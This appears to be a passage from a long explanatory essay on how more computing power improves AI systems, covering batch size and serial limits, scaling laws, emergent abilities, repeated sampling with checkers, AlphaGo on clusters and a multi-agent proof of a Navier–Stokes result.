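Here *S*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of steps, which requires very large batches, and *E*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of examples, which requires very small batches. The critical batch size is *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ.

| Batch size, against the critical size | Steps, against the minimum | Examples, against the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
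| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and raises the total work by a factor of only 1.8. Another tenfold increase cuts the number of steps by less than half and multiplies the work by 5.5. As in Amdahl's law, part of the job stays serial no matter how many chips the company buys.

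The critical size varies widely. In experiments by McCandlish and colleagues, useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of pictures for image recognition to millions of moments of play for the computer game Dota 2. The critical size grew as a network improved during training, and their theory predicts that it is larger for more complex tasks. Clusters are therefore most useful for difficult training jobs, which also need them most.

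McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size without trial and error, from how much the best change to the model varies between examples. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues found this method unreliable for language models, with estimates several orders of magnitude too low. They took saved copies of two models from different points in training and continued each with larger and larger batches to find the largest that did no harm. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million words and word fragments. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, they trained a model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps.

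Larger training runs still need more steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from Zhang and colleagues in which the critical batch size, in pieces of text, is 22.91 × *D*^0.47, where *D* is the total amount of training text. With a hundred times as much text, the batch can be about nine times as large, so training takes about eleven times as many steps.

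NVIDIA rates its racks on the job of training on 100 trillion pieces of text in a month. Under the rule, the critical batch for that job would be about 87 million pieces, and the run would need about 1.15 million steps of about 2.3 seconds each. This run is far larger than any the paper applied the rule to, the largest of which used 152 billion pieces. If the critical size stayed at the 17 million pieces that Merrill and colleagues measured, the run would need six million steps, each lasting less than half a second.

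A shortage of new text would further limit how many processors can usefully work together. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same text. The best batch size was about 64 sequences of text, whereas published recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048. The noisier estimates from small batches probably help stop a network from memorising repeated text. In some cases a small batch on fewer chips produced a better model than a large batch on more chips, even with the same time limit.

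Extrapolating from much smaller models, Min estimates that a model with 70 billion internal numbers and 10 trillion pieces of text could need more than 20 years of consecutive steps to come close to its best result. A company would presumably settle for a slightly worse model long before then. But if the estimate is right, even unlimited chips would not bring the best result within reach, because the steps have to run one after another.

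### Delays in the network

A cluster's connections limit both how much data can move per second and how quickly a message can arrive. Buying more chips and cables can increase the amount of data carried per second, but it does not shorten the delay.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one message between servers is delayed by about a microsecond, even over connections designed for speed. Moravec expected roughly the same delay from his network in 1976. The wait now wastes far more computation, because a Rubin chip can perform 17.5 billion operations in a microsecond, while a PDP-10 could carry out one instruction.

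Delay still matters little in training, because each step takes so long. In the simplified network that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse, a step passes forwards and then backwards through every layer, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. They allow nine microseconds for the unavoidable delays in each multiplication. A network with 100 layers then needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per step. For NVIDIA's job, these delays would add up to between one and six hours of the month.

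They also estimated how large a three-month training run could get with the chips and methods of 2024. Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend more and more time waiting for data. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, delays would make the run impossible, however many chips were used. Better connections might raise the upper limit a hundredfold. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers. The results depend heavily on uncertain assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

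The lower limit was a hundred times the size of the largest training run in 2024. Colossus 2, at its size in November 2026, could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in three months if its chips achieved 40% of their rated speed, so the site is large enough to test the estimate if its owner devotes all of it to one model. Its newer chips have faster connections than the H100, so the waiting may begin somewhat later.

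Forty percent is realistic. Meta achieved about that in 2024 when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,384 H100s.

Companies can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. Google divided the network among chips that were close together and the data among more distant groups, because chips that share a network have to communicate more often. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. That delay hardly matters once per batch, but if the chips had to wait that long at each of the 400 multiplications in a 100-layer network, every step would take an extra two seconds. The amount of data is a harder problem, since two sites training a model of 10 trillion numbers would each have to receive 10 trillion numbers from the other after every batch.

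### Problems with long chains of steps

The serial steps in training come from the method, and a better method might need fewer. But some problems may need a long chain of steps whatever the method. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a group of people could fill in many of the blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so they have to make the deductions one at a time. Extra people would speed up a hundred easy puzzles but not one hard puzzle, even though the total work may be the same.

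The formal definition uses circuits of simple logical units arranged in layers. A problem is *parallel* if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly with the size of the problem, like a power of its logarithm. Otherwise, it is *inherently serial*. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems a single processor can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

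Rule 110 is a pattern of black and white cells in which eight simple rules determine each row from the row above. There seems to be no general way to find the colour of a cell a million rows down without working through the rows in order. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but many slow processors may not be able to solve a problem like this as quickly as one fast processor.

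The same limit affects language models. Their usual design, the transformer, produces each piece of text in one pass through a fixed number of layers. It can do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel within each layer, but it cannot add layers when a question needs a longer chain of reasoning. Earlier proofs, which Liu and colleagues summarise, show that a single pass can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, however large the problem is. If the widespread belief about serial problems is correct, no transformer can solve every case of such a problem in one pass.

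Step-by-step output removes this limit. When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it in its next pass and build on it, much as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 pieces of text before answering has used 100,000 layers in sequence.

A cluster does little to speed up this writing. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that an A100, an NVIDIA chip older than the H100, needs about 100 microseconds per multiplication of tables to work efficiently. With 200 multiplications in a row, each piece of text takes 20 milliseconds, so a model can write about 50 pieces per second. Serving many users at once does not raise that rate for any of them. Newer or more specialised chips, particularly those that keep the model's numbers close to the arithmetic units, can raise the rate much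 more than adding chips of the same kind.

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI will need more serial computation, not just more computation overall, to progress in reasoning, planning and the simulation of physical systems. They want developers to report the two separately and hardware companies to build faster processors as well as more of them. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which a program learned to control a simulated human body. A network with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers that were sixteen times as wide.

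The hypothesis is plausible, but its proofs apply only to the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows without limit. Liu and colleagues accept that most practical cases might have parallel solutions, or approximate ones that are good enough. A network with enough layers could also solve every Sudoku of the usual size in one pass. The argument that mathematical questions are inherently serial relies partly on their resemblance to a known problem about circuits.

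Problems whose steps must happen in order can also benefit from a cluster if each step contains enough work. Gustafson's fluid simulation had to calculate each moment from the one before, but 1,024 processors still ran it over a thousand times as fast as one because they could share the arithmetic within each moment. Similarly, training a large network takes a million or more steps in order, and each contains enough work to occupy thousands of chips. The chips run short of work when the steps are small, as they are when a model writes a single answer.

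## What one larger model gains from more computing

Many processors can share the training of one large network, so a company with a bigger cluster can train a bigger network in the same few months. With more computing, networks get steadily and predictably better at predicting text. On particular tasks, they sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these jumps are real.

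### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In the second stage, it learns by reinforcement to solve problems, write code and be helpful. The usual measure of the first stage is pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage.

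Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and 1% gives 4.61. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training, and also call this average log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, so an average loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely words.

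### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained transformers with anything from under a thousand to 1.5 billion internal numbers, on up to 23 billion pieces of text, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve. If developers divide their compute well between the size of the model and the amount of text, then

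*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute used in training and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21% and a thousand times by 29%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million.

Each extra chip brought only a small gain, but the gains were dependable over a very wide range. A company could train a few small models, draw the curve, and estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

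In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice on how to divide the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the loss with

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of internal numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of training text. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The estimates were 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A* and 410.7 for *B*. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

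DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion internal numbers, on 300 billion pieces of text. For a test of the new rule it trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion pieces. Both runs used between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives

- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The smaller model should therefore predict text slightly better, and it did. It also scored about 67% on an exam covering 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher. A difference in loss of about 3% accompanied a noticeable difference in exam scores.

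The constant *E* also shows that the 2020 formula cannot hold indefinitely, since that formula predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows. On the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, even unlimited compute would only lower Chinchilla's loss from about 1.94 to 1.69.

Scores on tests also rise with size. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The clearest comparisons are within a family of models, because the developer trained its members in much the same way on much the same text:

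| Family | Internal numbers (billions) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7, 13, 34, 70 | 98, 106, 105, 114 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8, 70, 405 | 115, 125, 129 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 87, 102, 107, 113, 116, 119 |

Each larger model did better than the one before, with one small exception that is well inside the margin of error. The gains get smaller among the largest models. The table also supports Hoffmann and colleagues. Meta trained the 70-billion model of Llama 2 on 2 trillion pieces of text and the 8-billion model of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so each took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and their scores are almost equal. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's methods and text had improved in between, but "larger" clearly has to mean more compute, not just more internal numbers.

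An index like this cannot show whether any single ability appears suddenly, because it averages over many tests, and jumps at different model sizes would blend into a smooth rise.

### OpenAI's published losses

Companies rarely publish the losses of their leading models. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure for deciding how fast AI should advance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. A good predictor is a good compressor, because a program can store text in fewer bits when the predictor assigns it a high probability. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits for each piece of text, and 0.76 to 1.10 bits.

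OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
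| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

On this measure, a chatbot from 2022 scores 37% and a program that does original mathematics scores 47%. Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from the 37% figure. When the chart came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

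Loss also fell unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the chart's 13 released models for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

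One explanation needs no new discovery. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. If so, the models of 2026 combined two years of ordinary research with computing power that OpenAI already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the timing, but gw offers it only as the default hypothesis that other explanations should have to beat.

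Others worry about the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect a loss calculated per piece. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test text was small.

A more basic gap is that the chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show how loss changes with compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Under the 2020 formula, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. OpenAI may have used less and relied on better methods, so its losses neither confirm nor refute the formula. They show that loss was still falling in late 2026, when many people had expected pretraining to stop producing gains.

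### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, claimed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) identifies two further parts of their definition: performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the smaller models' curve.

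Wei and colleagues collected published results from five families of models and plotted each test score against training compute. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP and 13 billion internal numbers, and then improved sharply. On the 57-subject exam, models with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Another test asked whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Only Google's PaLM, with 540 billion internal numbers and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, did better than chance, while the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did not. *Emergence* (2025) counts 137 such abilities in an appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists unscrambling words and answering questions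 in Persian among them. It also cites Ganguli and colleagues, who saw a danger that a harmful ability might appear without warning when a company trains its next model.

A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford asked in a paper's title whether these abilities were a mirage. They pointed out that the tests often gave no credit for a partly right answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%, so steady improvement on each digit produces a jump in the score for whole answers.

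They tested this in three ways. First, they gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they scored only exact answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted how many pieces of the answer were wrong. Using more test questions also showed that even the small models got some sums exactly right. Next, they examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many of the claims came. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed any emergence, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. One of the two required an exact match, and the other gave full credit or none on multiple-choice questions. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in networks that process pictures, for example by counting a success only if the network classified every picture in a group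 correctly.

This is strong evidence that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that measures such as exact match jump while the underlying loss follows a smooth, predictable curve. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that the small models already had the ability in a usable form. Someone who needs the total of an invoice can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct. All-or-nothing scoring is a crude way to study what happens inside a network, but a sensible way to decide whether to use the network for such work.

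Some jumps remain even under finer scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and this pattern persisted under continuous measures. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition fits the Llama comparison better than one based on size, because a small model with enough training can reach the same threshold.

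Lu and colleagues, whom the same paper quotes, attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request. If they are right, a larger model gains one general skill that shows up in many tests rather than many separate abilities, though that would still be a considerable gain.

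Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that many studies call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, as with analogies or legal reasoning, though such an ability could develop gradually. The paper argues for judging the claims by the standards of complexity science, for example by whether a network has found a simpler, coarser description of its subject that lets it handle new cases, which a test score alone can't show. Newer experiments have not settled the matter. The 2026 study of multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine several facts, found results consistent with sudden transitions but tested too few model sizes to confirm them.

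### How smooth gains produce a threshold

Accuracy on each step matters most for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes in different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *r* completes the task with probability *r*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.5% |
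| 95% | 50 | 8% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

The models in the last three rows would all get an A on a test of single steps. But for a company that wants to hand over the whole task, the model in the second row is useless, the one in the third needs constant checking, and the one in the fourth does the job.

How sudden the change looks depends partly on which models people test. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the number of mistakes, starting from 8% per step, five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, would complete the task 2%, 13%, 36%, 61% and 78% of the time. Success rises steadily across the five, but somebody who tested only the first and the fourth would report that the ability had appeared suddenly. Wei and colleagues often had only a handful of model sizes in each family, with large gaps between them.

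The threshold also rises with the length of the task. To succeed half the time, a model needs 98.6% reliability per step on a 50-step task and 99.86% on a 500-step task. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish, so steady improvement keeps making new kinds of work possible.

Real tasks break both assumptions. A model that corrects nine out of ten of its own mistakes raises its reliability per step from 95% to 99.5%, and completes all 50 steps 78% of the time. But one hard step can make the whole task fail. If a model performs 49 steps at 99.9% reliability and the last at 1%, it almost always fails, and improving on the 49 will not help.

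The 50-step example therefore supports the claim that a larger model has abilities that are new in *practice*, since the weaker model completes the task too rarely to be relied on. It doesn't support an advantage in principle, because one processor could eventually do the same work. Better thinking, the remaining sense of "qualitative", would require something like the hard last step, which only the larger model can do. The tipping points that Du and colleagues found are the best evidence for this, though a model that scores at chance on a test may still know part of the answer, but not enough to do better than guessing.

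### What loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all the text, and most text is easy to predict. Suppose one piece of text in every thousand depends on difficult reasoning, such as the result of a calculation. One model gives the right piece a probability of 1% in those cases and another gives it 90%, but they perform equally everywhere else. Their losses differ by only (ln 0.9 − ln 0.01)/1,000, or 0.0045, about half a percent of GPT-4's loss. The two models would look the same on the chart. A model can also lower its loss by learning trivial patterns in its text, such as how programmers at one company name their files.

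OpenAI's models show that abilities can improve a lot with little change in loss. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5.2 scored 153, a larger gap than between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stage of training and from reasoning models. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also raised abilities a great deal and hardly changed the loss.

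The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which loss does not capture. This is a hypothesis, published in a type of note that METR describes as unfinished work.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress loss can explain. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the underlying model's loss before later training. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year,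 or 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best public models improved. The uncertainty around that share is wide, from 35% to 75%.

By that estimate, about half of the recent gain in these models was associated with better prediction of text, and the rest came from other sources. Ivanov got nearly the same result with web pages as with code, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code badly distorted its chart. However, he studied only open models from an 18-month period, and he does not know whether the leading companies' unpublished models follow the same pattern.

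## What longer thinking and many copies gain from more computing

A company with a cluster can also use its computing power to let a model it has already trained work longer on each problem, or to run thousands of copies of that model at the same time. A cluster suits the second use better, because the steps of one long chain of reasoning must happen in order, while copies can all work at once.

### Longer thinking

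A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can build on earlier steps or drop an approach that fails. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to do this. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and training strengthens the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers.

OpenAI's o1, the first well-known model of this kind, appeared in September 2024. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an ordinary model of the time, solved 12%. The two models were trained differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to thinking time. OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time they multiplied the compute for thinking by the same factor, so each further gain took more compute than the last.

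In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues varied the thinking time of a single model, s1. Whenever the model was about to finish, they added the word "Wait" to its text, which made it continue. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, and levelled off after about six extensions, after which the model tended to repeat itself. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns against equating such scores with those from many separate attempts, even when both methods use the same amount of compute.

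A single chain of reasoning would run almost as well on just enough chips to hold the model as on the whole cluster. The rest of the cluster is more useful in training, when a company has to generate and grade huge numbers of long answers.

### Many attempts at one problem

Copies of a model can attempt the same problem separately. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

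1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its tries. The probability that 300 tries all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 tries produce at least one right answer about 95% of the time. With 100 tries the figure is 63%, and with 600 it is 99.8%. More tries can therefore make an unreliable model a fairly reliable source of right answers, if somebody can pick them out.

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues, measured *coverage*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. In one test, which used real faults in published software, a coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it fixed 56% at least once.

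If every fault had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. But a model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half gains nothing from extra attempts, even though its average success rate is 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

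### Recognising the right answer

Trying every combination on a safe works because the door opens when the combination is right, but most problems have no such automatic check. One substitute is a majority vote, in which the company submits the answer that the copies give most often. Iyengar shows that the accuracy of a vote among Llama's answers stayed near 43% on the mathematics problems, while coverage reached 98%. At least one copy almost always found the right answer, but a wrong answer was often more common.

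A company can also use a checker, such as a set of software tests or another AI model. Let *t* be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A share *tp* of all attempts are then right and accepted, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) are wrong and accepted. If the company picks at random among the accepted answers, its success rate cannot rise above

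*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

however many attempts it makes. For the model that succeeds in 1% of its tries, and a checker that accepts every right answer, Iyengar's formula gives these results:

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Success with 300 tries | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 9% |

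A checker that accepts one in a hundred wrong answers halves the success rate here. The model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, so the checker accepts about as many wrong answers as right ones. Stroebl and colleagues found in 2024 that imperfect software tests limit the benefit of repeated attempts in this way.

The limit appears quickly on hard problems. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model attempted 441 geometry problems. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the answers that a trained checker selected rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%, so a user would notice almost no gain from twice the computing power.

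Asking more judges does not always help, because a wrong answer that fools one judge tends to fool the others. If most judges would accept a plausible mistake, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge is. Iyengar found that on one mathematics test, adding AI judges lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct, though this did not happen on a science test.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that right answers can be plentiful and still impossible to identify. Suppose a model is equally likely to pick any of a hundred actions, 99 of them safe, and nothing in its output depends on which one is dangerous. A selector that sees only the model's proposals gets no information about which action to avoid, even from a million proposals.

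Mathematics is the most favourable case. A proof in Lean either passes the computer's check or fails, so a laboratory can discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. It only has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant and that the checker has no loopholes.

### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind first beat a professional Go player, is an early example of one AI spread over many machines. Its designers ran it on different amounts of hardware, so the effect of extra processors is easy to see. One neural network proposed promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. The program used both to explore a tree of possible continuations, and it also played quick games through to the end to see who won. It then chose the move it had explored most.

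Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, measured playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. They gave each version two seconds per move:

| Ordinary processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
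| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The second graphics chip added 557 points. Going from one machine with 8 chips to a cluster with 176 added 250 points, and the cluster won 77% of its games against the single machine. The last 104 chips added 28 points.

Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2908. By these ratings, a single machine was about his equal, and the cluster should have won about four games in five against him. The cluster version won their formal match in October 2015 by five games to none. More processors therefore took the program from roughly a professional's level to clearly above it, although the single machine could have explored as many positions with a longer time limit.

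Better methods made a larger difference than the cluster. When Silver and colleagues removed the network that estimated the winner, the single-machine version's rating fell by 474 points, almost twice what the cluster added. Just over a year after the Fan Hui match, a newer AlphaGo running on one machine with four of Google's own AI chips was rated 4858. Some of its lead over the earlier version may have come from further training, but none came from using more machines during a game.

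### Ten thousand agents on one problem

An *agent* is a model that works through many steps on its own and can use tools, such as by running code. In September 2026 a large team of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the standard equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had not known for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

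OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. People divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

The agents first succeeded on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that such a flow can also break down. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.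 GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or about a century of one agent's time. This is an upper estimate because some agents joined partway through. The Euler solution took at most 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Alpöge had been using. OpenAI denied this, though its proof used a similar method.

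This is a clear example of an ability that is new in practice, since no company would have waited a century for one agent to do the same work. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a smaller team, so it is unclear whether the job needed 10,000 agents. The groups that tried to prove smoothness were bound to fail, and others may have repeated one another's work. Part of the success also came from a better model. OpenAI was still training it and switched to an improved version during the run.

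### When many copies count as one AI

Whether 10,000 agents make up one AI depends on how much they share. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a single agent as a system that reasons in one place and has one stream of memory, so every step can use everything that came before. Agents in a team have separate memories and must compress what they know into messages, which always leaves something out.

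Memory, goals and the speed of communication give three ways to compare the systems described so far:

| System | Memory | Goal | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model divided among many chips | One set of internal numbers and one text | One answer | In every layer, for every piece of text |
| AlphaGo on a cluster | One search tree | One move | Throughout the few seconds of each move |
| OpenAI's agents | Separate texts, with messages between them | One problem, in several versions | One message for about 48,000 pieces of text |

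The last entry comes from OpenAI's totals for the Navier–Stokes work: 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion pieces of text. Each agent sent about three messages an hour and wrote roughly the length of a short novel for every message it sent. The agents may also have learned from each other through files or through summaries that people passed on.

It makes sense to call the first two systems single AIs, because their chips hold parts of one calculation and no chip could give a sensible answer by itself. The Navier–Stokes agents were more like a research institute with unusually similar staff, which fits what Bostrom called a collective intelligence, because each agent could have continued alone. Sharing a goal does not make them one mind, just as it does not make the people in a company one mind.

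If every agent could use every other agent's full memory as easily as its own, there would be little reason to count them separately. At present, the distinction between a team of agents and a single larger model matters mainly because the team has problems that the single model does not.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four kinds of team, each with no more than about four agents. In the first, a leader assigned the work. In the second, the members talked to one another. The third combined these two methods, and in the fourth the members worked alone and pooled their results. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so any gain had to come from how the team organised the work.

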